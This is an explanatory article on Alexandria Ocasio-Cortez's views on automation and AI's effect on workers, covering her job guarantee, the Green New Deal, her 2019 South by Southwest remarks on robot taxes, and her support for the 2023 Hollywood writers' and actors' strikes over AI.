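# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on automation, AI and workers

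## Ocasio-Cortez's job guarantee and the Green New Deal, 2018 to early 2019

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, has represented New York's 14th district, in the Bronx and Queens, in the US House of Representatives since 2019. She has argued that automation, including by AI, harms workers because of who owns its gains and what happens to people without jobs. Her first widely reported remarks on the subject came in March 2019. By then she had campaigned on a job guarantee, a government promise of a paid job to everyone who wants one. She had also put it into the Green New Deal, a congressional resolution that combines rapid decarbonization with guaranteed jobs and social rights.

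Ocasio-Cortez came to Congress as an outsider. In June 2018 she won the Democratic primary by 57.5 to 42.5 percent against Joe Crowley, the incumbent since 1999. *This is the platform that launched Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez* (Haltiwanger, 2018) reported that she was 28, had never run for office before and had been working as a bartender less than a year earlier. She belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America and had worked as an organizer for Senator Bernie Sanders. Nearly 70 percent of her campaign money came from individual contributions under $200, according to Fortune (2018). Seven years later, NPR (2025) called her a veteran lawmaker with working relationships among Democrats and even some Republicans. Her committee work most relevant to technology came late. The *Economy* page of her congressional office lists her remarks on the psychological and economic dangers of AI at a hearing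 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee.

### A public option for jobs

Her 2018 platform included a Federal Jobs Guarantee with a $15 minimum wage indexed to inflation, full healthcare, and child and sick leave. The fuller wording in The Five Fifths' candidate profile, *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez*, names parks, childcare and environmental conservation as the kinds of work she had in mind. She gave her reason on her campaign website in October 2018, writing that anyone "willing and able to work" should not struggle to find employment (preserved in OnTheIssues' *Alexandria Ocasio Cortez Jobs*).

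Ocasio-Cortez told The Nation that a job guarantee was "basically a public option for jobs", as quoted in *The new demand for an old idea* (2018). A public option is a government service that people may choose over private ones, and its terms set a minimum standard for private providers. Pavlina Tcherneva's *The Job Guarantee* (2018), a Levy Economics Institute working paper that shaped much of that year's discussion, opens with the same phrase. Tcherneva defines the guarantee as a permanent, federally funded and locally run program that offers voluntary work at a living wage to anyone ready and willing to take it.

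Common Dreams (2018), a progressive news site, described how the job guarantee would work. Congress would fund it, the Department of Labor would supervise it, and local governments, nonprofits, social enterprises and cooperatives would do most of the daily administration. "Community jobs banks" would list the work that each place needed, and administrators would fit jobs to applicants, including people with disabilities or criminal records. Pay would be about $15 an hour plus benefits such as health insurance. The nearest American precedent is the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that put unemployed people to work on schools, parks and post offices, although the guarantee would be permanent. Enrollment would rise in a recession and fall when private employers began hiring again. Participation would be voluntary, and people could draw unemployment insurance or welfare instead.

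Unlike a job guarantee, a universal basic income gives everyone a regular cash payment, whether or not they work. Business Insider's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez accidentally released a document* explains that Andrew Yang, then a long-shot presidential candidate, proposed $1,000 a month for every American aged 18 to 64, and that Alaska already sends nearly all its residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue. A job guarantee would offer another job to a toll collector replaced by a machine, while a basic income would provide money and let the toll collector decide whether to work. Some advocates saw no need to choose between the two policies. In These Times, a left-wing magazine, responded to the question of why government should not simply hand out money with "Why not all of the above?"

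### Cost, useful work and private employers

Supporters put the direct cost at 1.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP, or roughly $270 billion to $490 billion a year based on 2018 US GDP. They expected savings on unemployment and welfare benefits to reduce the net cost to between 0.8 and 2 percent. Such an estimate depends heavily on how many people enroll, and the program could also attract people who already have jobs. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat who later sponsored her own job guarantee measure, noted in the *Pressley Federal Jobs Guarantee Bill Summary* (2024) that 24 percent of full-time workers earned less than $15 an hour. A public job at $15 with health insurance would be a raise for many of them.

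Advocates reply that most of these workers would stay where they were, because their employers would have to match the public offer. Common Dreams presents this as a main attraction, since the "long line of job seekers outside the employer's door" would disappear, and with it employers' greatest advantage in wage bargaining. This is plausible, but it moves the cost onto firms and their customers. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's assurance that the program would not displace private work. Some businesses that can pay $10 an hour cannot pay $15 plus insurance, and their staff would end up on the public payroll. A defender can reasonably say that such jobs are no great loss, but that concedes the displacement. A higher wage floor would also give employers another reason to automate, though the guarantee, unlike a minimum wage alone, would offer a public job to workers who lost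 theirs.

Whether there is enough useful work is harder to settle on paper. Tcherneva wants to separate the offer of a job from its profitability so that projects serve community needs, which means someone other than the market must judge whether a job is worth doing. Advocates would leave that to local people, through participatory budgeting and public input, and they readily suggest work such as childcare, elder care, weatherizing houses, planting trees and restoring wetlands. But much climate construction needs apprenticeships, and Tcherneva herself says that infrastructure is not an especially good route to full employment. A workforce that shrinks whenever the private economy picks up is also a poor way to staff a nursery or a ten-year building program. Common Dreams suggests training participants for permanent jobs and turning established projects into municipal agencies. That would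 help, but the projects would then be ordinary public services with permanent budgets.

### The resolution of February 2019

The job guarantee was part of the Green New Deal from the start. In late 2018, Ocasio-Cortez joined young climate activists who were occupying the office of Nancy Pelosi, the incoming House speaker, and brought a plan for a special House committee. The plan's *Draft Text for Proposed Addendum to House Rules for 116th Congress* included a job guarantee "to assure a living wage job to every person who wants one". It also listed "basic income programs" among the additional measures the committee might adopt.

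Pelosi did not grant the committee that the activists wanted. On February 7, 2019, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 109* (2019), with a companion in the Senate from Ed Markey of Massachusetts. The basic income programs had gone. The guarantee remained: a job with a family-sustaining wage, family and medical leave, paid vacations and retirement security for "all people of the United States". Around it stood a fairly complete labor program:

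- training and higher education for everyone, with a focus on the communities most exposed to climate change and economic decline;
- union jobs at prevailing wages, with local hiring and chances of advancement;
- a stronger right to organize and bargain collectively, and tougher enforcement of wage, hour and safety rules across all employers;
- investment in places that depend on carbon-heavy industries, and "wage and benefit parity for workers affected by the transition".

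The resolution omits the $15 figure from her platform and does not say who would do the hiring. The parity clause deserves more notice than it got, because a guaranteed job at $15 an hour would not make up for a pipeline welder's lost union wage. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, made a similar complaint. The Intercept's *The Rise and Rollout of AOC's Green New Deal* (2023) quotes him as saying that oil and gas jobs paid middle-class wages and that renewable energy jobs still did not. On paper, at least, the resolution addressed his complaint by providing that workers who lost their jobs in the transition would keep their standard of pay.

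The resolution was nonbinding, so even if both chambers had passed it, Congress would have needed separate legislation to create any jobs. NPR's *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Releases Green New Deal Outline* (2019) judged that the job guarantee would be very difficult to implement and that the full package could cost trillions. Paul Bledsoe of the center-left Progressive Policy Institute told Louis Jacobson (2019), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that he kept hearing people say climate legislation was hard enough "without also guaranteeing everyone a job". The Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that worked on the resolution with Ocasio-Cortez, had bet instead that jobs would attract voters who didn't respond to emissions targets. A Civis Analytics poll gave that view some support, with 52 percent in favor of a job guarantee and 29 percent opposed.

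H. Res. 109 had 102 sponsors, all Democrats, and got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019). The Senate voted down its version in March 2019, with most Democrats abstaining. Rhiana Gunn-Wright, who had led the drafting, told Democracy Now! that the abstentions did not mean opposition. A second House version, with 105 Democratic sponsors, also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021).

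Pressley, who had cosponsored H. Res. 109, also proposed the guarantee outside the Green New Deal, in a resolution called the *Federal Jobs Guarantee* (2024). It emphasized racial justice and Franklin Roosevelt's "right to a useful and remunerative job". Representative Greg Casar of Texas has since proposed a jobs bill funded from AI. By August 2026, Ocasio-Cortez's own office was using more modest wording. Its economy page still described the Green New Deal as her first piece of legislation, but said it "would create millions of jobs" in infrastructure, not that it would guarantee a job to everyone who asked.

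### "Unable or unwilling to work"

In February 2019 hardly anyone argued about these provisions, because all the attention was on a background paper from her office. The *Green New Deal FAQ*, which her staff emailed to reporters and posted in a slightly different version on her website, listed eight guarantees. The first was a job with a family-sustaining wage, and the last was "economic security for all who are unable or unwilling to work".

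Her office took the page down the same day, but its explanations conflicted. Saikat Chakrabarti, her chief of staff, called it "bad copy". On February 8 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson asked Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who advised her, why Americans should pay people who were unwilling to work. "We never would, right?" Hockett replied, and he suggested that Republicans had circulated a doctored document. Business Insider (2019) reported that Ocasio-Cortez retweeted a clip of the exchange. She then wrote that doctored versions were circulating, that her office had also uploaded a draft and removed it, and that the submitted resolution was the only real one. Chakrabarti said staff had published an unfinished draft by mistake.

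Fake versions did exist, but FactCheck.org's *The Facts on the 'Green New Deal'* (2019) found the disputed line in both authentic versions and rated Hockett's claim false; he later admitted the error. The paper was not leaked, either. Danielle Kurtzleben of NPR wrote that Ocasio-Cortez's staff had emailed it to her newsroom, in a message that the conservative blog Hot Air (2019) reproduced. Evan Weber of Sunrise later told The Intercept that Ocasio-Cortez's team had written the FAQ "very rapidly and haphazardly" after a Politico story unsettled them three days before the launch. He meant mainly its passages on nuclear power and carbon capture, which went beyond the negotiated text. The plan depended on organized labor, but because of those passages it lost a supportive statement from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

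It is still unclear what the line meant. Big If True's *Fact check* (2019) pointed out that labor economists write of people "unable or unwilling to work at the prevailing wage rate", a group that includes those who turn down bad jobs. The site called its own reading guesswork, and that reading fits poorly with a list that begins by guaranteeing everyone a good job. Legal Insurrection's *Ocasio-Cortez paying those "unwilling to work" in Green New Deal FAQs* (2019) argued instead that the staff had blurted out what they believed. Salon's *AOC must reset a conversation stolen by the GOP* (2019) complained that critics had skipped the job guarantee a few lines above. The list as a whole makes most sense as a promise of work for those who want it and some kind of security for everyone else.

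That would be a large addition to a job guarantee, under which an able-bodied adult's income still depends on turning up for work. Her own platform had used the phrase "willing and able", and the FAQ line removed that condition. The resolution is vaguer, since its final clause lists "economic security" for all people of the United States with no work test, but Chakrabarti stated that it did not call for a basic income. Her office had therefore circulated the idea in both the committee draft and the FAQ, and disowned it when asked. Some opponents missed the distinction between a job guarantee and paying people who are unwilling to work. Ivanka Trump, then a White House adviser, objected to the Green New Deal's family-sustaining wage because "people want to work for what they get", as Fortune (2019) reported. That is a fair objection to paying the unwilling, but it does not apply to a job guarantee,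 since people would be working for their income.

### Where automation came in

The word "automation" appears nowhere in H. Res. 109, the FAQ or the committee draft, and none of them discusses machines replacing workers. H. Res. 109 attributes workers' trouble to deindustrialization and "antilabor policies", and its remedies include trade rules to stop jobs from moving overseas. Two passages come close to her later argument. One is a complaint that hourly wages have stagnated since the 1970s although workers produce more. The other is a requirement that the public receive "appropriate ownership stakes and returns on investment" where public money backs the Green New Deal. Both concern who receives the gains from a more productive economy, but neither mentions what makes it more productive.

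Earlier remarks by Ocasio-Cortez on automation are also hard to find. In March 2019, she told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that people ought to be able to welcome automated jobs. Engadget covered her answer in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez believes we should be excited about automated jobs* (2019). Michael Burke (2019) made the link to a federal jobs guarantee himself, adding in his report on the event for The Hill that her Green New Deal included one. The link is less natural than it looks, since she had spoken on stage of time free from paid work.

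## Ocasio-Cortez's remarks on automation at South by Southwest, March 2019

She gave that answer on Saturday, March 9, 2019, at South by Southwest, a film, music and technology festival held every spring in Austin, Texas. Briahna Gray, senior politics editor of The Intercept, interviewed her in a session titled "The Progressive Surge: How Did It Happen?" Hadadi (2019), in *SXSW 2019*, recalled waiting two hours in line at the Austin Convention Center to enter a ballroom where every seat filled.

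Race, class and the Green New Deal took up most of the conversation. Automation came up only when Gray took audience questions, according to the transcript from The Intercept (2019). A tech entrepreneur named Yael said she thought every day about the millions of jobs machines would replace, and asked Ocasio-Cortez how everyone could "still earn a living, or even find a purpose" in an economy with fewer jobs.

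Ocasio-Cortez began her reply by saying that automation would reach every system the country has, and so it also meant "automating injustice". She had previously criticized the human biases built into AI systems, Robertson noted in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez says ‘we should be excited about automation’*, a report for The Verge. This time she made an economic argument, that technology would speed up the growth of inequality unless the country changed how it handled "the production of wealth". She said most Americans did not feel the national prosperity.

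She then said that nobody should feel nervous about a toll collector no longer having to collect tolls, and that "we should be excited by that". People are not excited, she said, because "if you don't have a job, you are left to die". She mentioned distributing the wealth that automation creates, and a robot tax, which she credited to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. If the country adopted such ideas, she said, people could look forward to more time for learning, art, science, invention and "going to space", because "not all creativity needs to be bonded by wage".

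She finished by arguing that capitalism depends on scarcity and now has to create it artificially, because technology is bringing society close to "infinite resources". She said people should be working less than ever, but instead work 80 hours a week for as little as they are "desperate enough to accept", while a billionaire gets the rest. Gray called this "full Star Trek socialism".

### Facts and values in the argument

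Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Machines can take over dull work such as collecting tolls. This is a factual claim, and for toll booths an easy one.
2. People fear this because their income, and at worst their survival, depends on having a job. This is factual too, but exaggerated.
3. The fault therefore lies in how the country distributes wealth. This is partly a diagnosis and partly a value judgment, since it assumes that people without jobs are owed a share.
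4. With a fairer distribution, people could use the time for art, science and invention. This is a prediction, and it takes for granted that unpaid activity can be as worthwhile as a job.

The phrase "left to die" drew the quickest rebuttal. The Washington Times (2019) asked where all the taxpayers' money for food stamps, housing assistance and basic living aid had gone. The phrase is wrong if taken literally, but aid was limited. Most states stopped paying unemployment insurance after 26 weeks, and able-bodied adults under 50 without children could generally draw food stamps for only three months in three years unless they worked or trained. Many Americans also get their health insurance from an employer. Earlier in the session, Ocasio-Cortez had spoken of people who die because they cannot afford insulin. The phrase is more than rhetoric for someone like a toll collector with diabetes,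 who could lose health insurance along with a job to automation.

The claim of "infinite resources" is harder to defend. Software costs little to copy, but land, energy and a good nurse's time are limited, and the Green New Deal itself is based on a limit to what the atmosphere can absorb. Earlier in the hour, she gave a better example of artificial scarcity when she described empty penthouses in New York, some of them an owner's third or fourth home, in a city with record homelessness. That example is about who owns the housing and doesn't depend on resources being infinite.

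Her standard of fairness also fails to help workers whom machines replace. She said people would work far less if their pay matched the wealth they produce, and earlier that workers, not chief executives, create it. But once a machine collects the tolls, the toll collector produces nothing, so a rule of pay according to production would award the collector nothing. A different principle, that people deserve a decent life whether or not they produce, would help the collector. She voiced that principle later in the session, telling a questioner from Norway that human worth is "intrinsic to being a human being on this planet". A defender could add that the machine embodies earlier workers' labor and often publicly funded research, so the public has some claim on its earnings. That justifies sharing the gains widely, but it gives the former toll collector no greater claim than anyone else.

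### What Gates proposed

Gates had suggested the robot tax two years earlier in an interview with the news site Quartz, transcribed in Delaney (2017), *Bill Gates*. He imagined a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. The government collects income and social security taxes on that income, so if a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He meant the level of the worker's taxes, which Fortune (2017) described as the amount that the business and the worker would have paid in taxes and social security.

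Gates left the form of the tax open. Some of it could come from the profits of saving labor and some from a direct charge on robots, according to Bruegel (2017), a Brussels think tank. The economist Varoufakis (2017) saw a difficulty. A robot earns no income, so the government would have to base the owner's charge on the replaced worker's last salary. That would work when a farmer replaces a harvester driver with a machine, but it is much less clear what to charge a new factory that never employed anyone.

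The 90 percent rate does not appear in the Quartz interview. Robertson corrected it in her report, writing that "that's not a number we've found in his statements". Engadget and AM 570 The Answer's *Ocasio-Cortez Says People Should be Happy About Automation Taking Their Jobs* both described taxing robots at 90 percent as Gates's solution. Ocasio-Cortez never said what the 90 percent would apply to. It could be the money a robot saves, the income it generates or a company's whole profit, which would be very different taxes. Her remark that Gates was "really talking about" taxing corporations is more accurate. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) explained that the tax would fall on a robot's owners or makers.

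Gates and Ocasio-Cortez also had different goals. Gates hoped to slow automation somewhat and to pay for people to move into work that needs human empathy, such as caring for the elderly or teaching smaller classes. Robertson observed that Ocasio-Cortez played down paid work altogether.

Economists were mostly unimpressed with the tax. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress" in 2017. Robert Seamans of New York University argued that it would discourage investment, and would reduce hiring and wage growth where robots make workers more productive. RealClearMarkets' *AOC Gets the Positives of Robots Right, Until She Goes Wrong* (2019) applied the same objection to Ocasio-Cortez while welcoming her optimism about robots.

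Gates repeated the proposal in August 2026 and suggested also taxing AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure and sell AI use. He also had a better argument for it. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense, so the tax code already favors the machine. Removing that advantage is hardly protectionism, but it would justify only a modest tax, nowhere near 90 percent.

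### The toll collector, with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the details. A toll collector earns $40,000 a year. The road's operator installs a machine that does the same job for $10,000 a year, saving $30,000. For Gates's version, suppose the taxes on the old job came to $9,000. The job guarantee pays $15 an hour, as in Ocasio-Cortez's 2018 platform, for a 40-hour week.

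| Arrangement | Operator keeps each year | Toll collector receives | Toll collector's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | $30,000 | Nothing from the operator | Free, but without pay |
| 90 percent tax on the saving, paid to the collector | $3,000 | $27,000 | Free |
| Gates's tax, spent on training and care jobs | $21,000 | Help toward another job | Training, then work |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour | $30,000 | $31,200 and health insurance | Full-time work |

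With no redistribution, the operator takes the whole gain and the collector bears the whole loss, which is what Ocasio-Cortez was complaining about. The 90 percent tax gives the collector most of the gain, but still leaves them $13,000 short of the old wage. Even a 100 percent tax would leave them $10,000 short, because that much of the wage now pays for the machine. The collector is still better off if they would happily give up $13,000 for a year without collecting tolls, or if they can earn more than that in a part-time job.

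The operator's incentives are a bigger problem for her argument. A gain of $3,000 is little reason to install a machine. If it breaks down often or drivers hate it, the operator will keep the collector, and no one will gain free time for art or science. A tax that high would prevent much of the automation she wanted people to welcome. Gates's version would leave the operator $21,000, a clear reason to automate.

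Who gets the $30,000 also depends on who owns the road or bridge. Many belong to public authorities, and in those cases the money would go to drivers or taxpayers rather than to a billionaire, though the collector would still lose the job.

The guaranteed job pays more than the tax would, but $8,800 less than the booth job did, and it puts the collector back to work 40 hours a week. A 90 percent tax on the operator's saving would cover $27,000 of the wage, so the two policies could be combined. The collector would then have the security Ocasio-Cortez promised in her platform, but not the free time she talked about in Austin.

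### Guaranteed work or freedom from work

Both a federal jobs guarantee and Ocasio-Cortez's hopes for automation came up in the session. Gray played a 2018 clip in which Ocasio-Cortez listed the guarantee among her commitments. Just before the automation question, Ocasio-Cortez told the audience that the country's mission should include "a dignified living wage" for all jobs. Minutes later, she looked forward to a society in which people would need jobs less.

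Both ideas respond to the same fear, but one would give everyone a job and the other would let people live without one. When she spoke of being "left to die," she was objecting to having to depend on a job, and a job guarantee would not end that dependence.

The best argument for combining a job guarantee with shorter hours is that the guarantee is voluntary and the two policies belong to different stages. For now, a public job protects people while machines are still far from doing most of the work. As machines do more, the guaranteed week could shrink from 40 hours to 30 or 20 at the same weekly pay. That would fit Ocasio-Cortez's remark that people should be working "the least amount" they ever have. The program is coherent, but she did not propose it, and the Green New Deal resolution, introduced a month earlier, does not shorten the working week.

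She also offered no specific plan for dealing with automation, Robertson noted. It would be unfair to expect draft legislation in reply to a question from the floor, and she had already defended setting goals before working out details, saying that much of the technology did not exist when President Kennedy promised to reach the moon. But the order of steps affects people's livelihoods with automation, as it did not with the moon landing. Companies automate whenever it is profitable, and if Congress takes ten years to agree on a tax, the toll collector spends those ten years under the old system. She made excitement about automation conditional on a reformed economy, and did not say how people should feel about machines that arrive before the reforms.

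Others in Congress have since proposed some of the missing steps. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a robot tax on large corporations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025). The most developed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 with two other House Democrats. The bill would tax large AI companies based on the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and use the money to fund a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs in housing, infrastructure and care, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The announcement does not name Ocasio-Cortez as a sponsor.

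The bill's tax rates would start at 2 and 3 percent when unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise as unemployment does, according to Fortune (2026). Those starting rates are far below 90 percent, and they avoid the operator's problem in the toll example because a company would keep nearly all the benefit of automating until job losses mounted. The bill is also meant to create more paid work, which would give the toll collector another job, as Gates wanted in 2017, but do little for someone who hoped to stop working.

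### Whether people want the free time

Yael had asked about purpose as well as income, but Ocasio-Cortez answered mostly about income. She treated purpose as something people would find for themselves once they had time and money. However, many people's jobs also give them colleagues, a routine and the sense that somebody needs them, which a $27,000 check does not replace.

Gates now puts great weight on the sense of purpose people get from work. He wrote in 2026 that critics of his tax are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society", and he thinks a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes his idea of "Human Reserved" jobs, such as childcare and jury service, which society would leave to people even if machines could do them. In an extreme version, he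 could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first. But it would be hard to justify keeping toll collectors, Ocasio-Cortez's example, in their booths just to give them a sense of purpose, and Gates has no settled rule for which jobs deserve protection.

In her defense, the misery of unemployed people is poor evidence about what free time would be like in the society she described, because their time comes with debt and anxiety. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, argued in a sympathetic reading of her remarks that free time is "bloody expensive" at present, as anyone out of work can attest, and that homelessness is the most extreme consequence. Comfortable retirees would be a fairer comparison, and plenty of them keep busy without a wage. She also never proposed to forbid paid work. But her list of art, science, invention and space travel suits some people much better than others, and it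 leaves out the many people who liked their jobs. Four years later, she backed [striking writers and actors who wanted to go on being paid for creative work].

### "Excited to lose their jobs"

Conservative outlets reported the answer as a gaffe. Howe's article for the media news site Mediaite, *AOC Says People Should Be Excited to Lose Their Jobs*, completed the headline with Ocasio-Cortez's remark about going to space. CBN used similar wording in *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Says Americans Should Be 'Excited' About Losing Jobs to Automation*. The headlines had some basis, since she did say "we should be excited by that" about the toll collector and gave the reason people are not excited a sentence later. But they left out the condition she set when she returned to excitement about automation in general, which was that people should be excited if the country changed its taxes or distributed the wealth.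 Telling workers to be glad of losing their jobs in the economy of 2019 would contradict the rest of her answer.

The body of the articles often kept her condition intact. Howe reported her points in order, beginning with "automating injustice". The Blaze, a conservative site, mocked her under the subheading "Don't worry, be happy" and mentioned her congressional salary, but it also quoted her on new tax structures and distributing wealth. The mild headline KTVU ran above a Fox News story, *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez says she isn't worried about rise of workplace robots*, was the least accurate, since she had opened by warning that technology would make inequality worse. In The Hill, Burke began his report with her bleakest line, about people who have no job being "left to die". Depending on the site, a reader could have thought she was either giddy or despairing.

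Some of Ocasio-Cortez's supporters also simplified her remarks. Hadadi wrote that she welcomed automation because most of the jobs it could replace do not pay a living wage, but Ocasio-Cortez did not say this in her answer. Robitzki came closer to what she said in *AOC*, a piece for the technology site Futurism, writing that she wanted people to embrace robot labor "if and only if" the government provided for those it displaced.

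The libertarian site Free the People partly supported Ocasio-Cortez in *AOC is (Sort of) Right About Automation*. It pointed out that few people mourn the washerwomen whom machines replaced, and defended even her line about space, since earlier automation had made the moon program possible. The site argued that people work to improve their standard of living, so it is good news if machines take on some of the burden. It agreed with her about machines but did not address her complaint about who profits from them.

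On the left, the popular label was "fully automated luxury communism", a half-serious name for a future in which machines do the work and everyone lives well. Boing Boing's *AOC feints towards fully automated luxury communism* took Ocasio-Cortez's premise to be that automation can bring comfort to all only if workers and owners share its dividends. The article gave the example of cleaning toilets, saying it would be unjust to automate the job and then discard the people who had been doing it. Robertson thought Ocasio-Cortez's vision was less utopian than that, though also less gloomy than the usual case for a basic income. The word "communism" does not fit what Ocasio-Cortez said. Earlier in the session she had explained that, to her, democratic socialism does not mean abolishing capital or having the government take over private business, and the remedies she mentioned for automation were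 a tax and a wider distribution of the proceeds.

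## Ocasio-Cortez's support for writers and actors in the 2023 Hollywood strikes

In Austin, Ocasio-Cortez had imagined machines doing dull work and leaving people free for art and invention. Four years later, she joined a picket line of Hollywood workers who feared that machines would take over their creative work. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, had gone on strike in May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters, followed in mid-July, and the two were on strike together for the first time since 1960.

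Both unions were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for studios and streaming services such as Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. Money was the biggest issue. WGA (2023) estimated that the writers' proposals would cost about $429 million a year and the studios' offer about $86 million. The writers wanted higher minimum pay, better residuals (payments for the reuse of their work) and a minimum number of writers on each series.

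The writers asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that no one train AI on the writers' work. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead. August (2023), a member of the guild's negotiating committee, wrote in *My history with AI* that the proposal depended on two contract terms, "literary material" and "source material". These terms affect who gets credit for a script and how much they earn. Without such limits, a studio could generate a rough draft with AI, hire a writer to fix it and pay only a rewrite fee. Techdirt criticized the AI demands in *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023).

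The actors wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica, a computer copy of a performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever. This was the union's paraphrase, written during the strike, not the studios' wording. Stevie Nelson, who had hosted 60 episodes of a Nickelodeon show, told Jacobin in *Hollywood Is on Strike Against High-Tech Exploitation* (2023) that there was enough footage of her for a studio to have a replica of her host other shows for the rest of her life.

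### Outside Netflix, July 24, 2023

Ocasio-Cortez came to the picket on a Monday morning with Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO. According to the World Socialist Web Site, about 200 writers and actors were marching outside the neighboring Manhattan offices of Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, and she stayed for about 40 minutes and spoke for three. The actors Sandra Bernhard, F. Murray Abraham and Tatiana Maslany were there too. Netflix had carried *Knock Down the House*, the 2019 documentary that featured her first campaign.

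Her main target was executive pay. "How many private jets does David Zaslav need?" she asked, referring to the chief executive of Warner Bros. Discovery. She said she could not understand how anyone could say "I need another $100 million before another person can have health care", Truthout's *AOC Joins SAG, WGA Picket* (2023) reported. Executive pay was a good example, but cutting it would not have covered the unions' demands. The writers and studios were $343 million a year apart, and the studios later said the actors' proposed share of streaming revenue would cost $800 million a year. The actors' union said that figure was overstated by 60 percent, Common Dreams reported.

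Ocasio-Cortez mentioned AI in one sentence: "While this is a fight against AI, more than AI ..." The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez joins writers and actors on the picket line* (2023) quoted the remark, and video from The Hollywood Reporter confirms it. Truthout started its quotation at "This is a fight against greed", so its readers would not have known she had mentioned AI.

The sentence fits her argument in Austin, where she had also blamed the distribution of wealth and not the machines, but it does not amount to a position on AI in film. She did not mention machine-written scripts, replicas or consent, and her other reported remarks that day were about wealth, health care, solidarity and Congress. She backed strikers who had AI demands, without saying which of those demands she supported. Greed also does not fully explain the problem, because a struggling studio with a modestly paid chief executive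 would have just as much reason to try saving money with a machine-written script or digitally scanned extras.

Her emphasis on greed let her connect the strike to disputes that were not about AI. She said workers across the country faced the same "unprecedented concentration of wealth and corporate greed". She told the crowd, "We are in a hot labor summer right now," and then talked about UPS workers in Queens, according to 1010 WINS's *PHOTOS* (2023). The Hill credited her with the phrase "hot labor summer", but Michigan Public (2023) had used it in June. She had joined UPS workers at practice pickets, and their union, the Teamsters, was ready to strike on August 1. UPS and the Teamsters reached an agreement instead, and by late August Fortune (2023) had described it as an encouraging precedent for Hollywood.

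### Did she come to contain the strike?

The sharpest attack came from her left, in the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication. It called her a "strikebreaker" and wrote that she "has been dispatched" to keep the strike from taking an anti-capitalist direction. It cited her part in preventing a threatened national rail strike in 2022 and her picket-line interview with the trade publication Deadline, in which she said that if the unions called on Congress, "that's something that we should absolutely consider". The site took this to mean that Congress would end the strike with her support.

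In November 2022, Ocasio-Cortez voted for the resolution that imposed a contract on railroad workers. She also voted for a companion measure to give them seven days of paid sick leave, but it failed in the Senate. A Hollywood striker therefore had some reason to ask what she meant by congressional action, which she did not explain. But she told Deadline that Congress should not act on its own, and that until the unions asked, it should "get out of their way and let the workers do their thing".

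Congress did stay out of the strikes. The writers struck for another nine weeks and the actors for another fifteen, and both strikes ended through bargaining. Federal mediators had been meeting the parties, but they could not impose a contract, as the site itself acknowledged. The site offered no evidence that anyone had sent her. Its complaint that she blamed individual executives rather than the profit system is stronger, since her line about private jets could be read that way. She also spoke of concentrated wealth, but she has never proposed abolishing private business, and on that point she and the site disagree.

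Critics on the right objected to her associating with Hollywood stars. Jaeger's *AOC pickets with Hollywood actors and writers on strike* quoted a social media user who accused her of helping "overpaid Hollywood elitists" after driving Amazon's jobs out of New York. But stars had the least to gain from the union contracts because they negotiate their own pay far above the union minimum. A Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams found that 67 percent of likely voters supported the strikes and 18 percent opposed them.

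### What the unions won in 2023

The writers' contract still lets studios generate screenplays with AI. Under the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material. A studio that hires a writer to work on an AI-generated screenplay must tell the writer where the text came from and treat them as the first writer on the project, so it can't pay less by calling the job a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but no company can require them to use it. The guild only reserved the right to argue that existing law or the contract forbids training AI on writers' work.

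These terms were considerably firmer than the studios' August offer. The guild had rejected that offer, which promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" by AI-written passages, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the deal would be a model for other industries that produce content.

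The actors' agreement, reached after a 118-day strike, is more detailed. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice and get separately signed consent. If the replica then appears in scenes the actor did not perform, the producer generally owes the actor their daily rate for the days those scenes would have taken to shoot.

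Using the replica in another film requires new consent and a new negotiation. The union said in October that the studios had wanted consent given on the first day of work to cover an entire franchise. The final terms allow early consent only for named projects, with a description of how the replica will appear in each.

SAG-AFTRA admitted in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that consent has a limit, since a producer can refuse to hire someone who declines to be scanned. A star can refuse and expect the producer to give in, but a background actor who needs the day's pay probably cannot.

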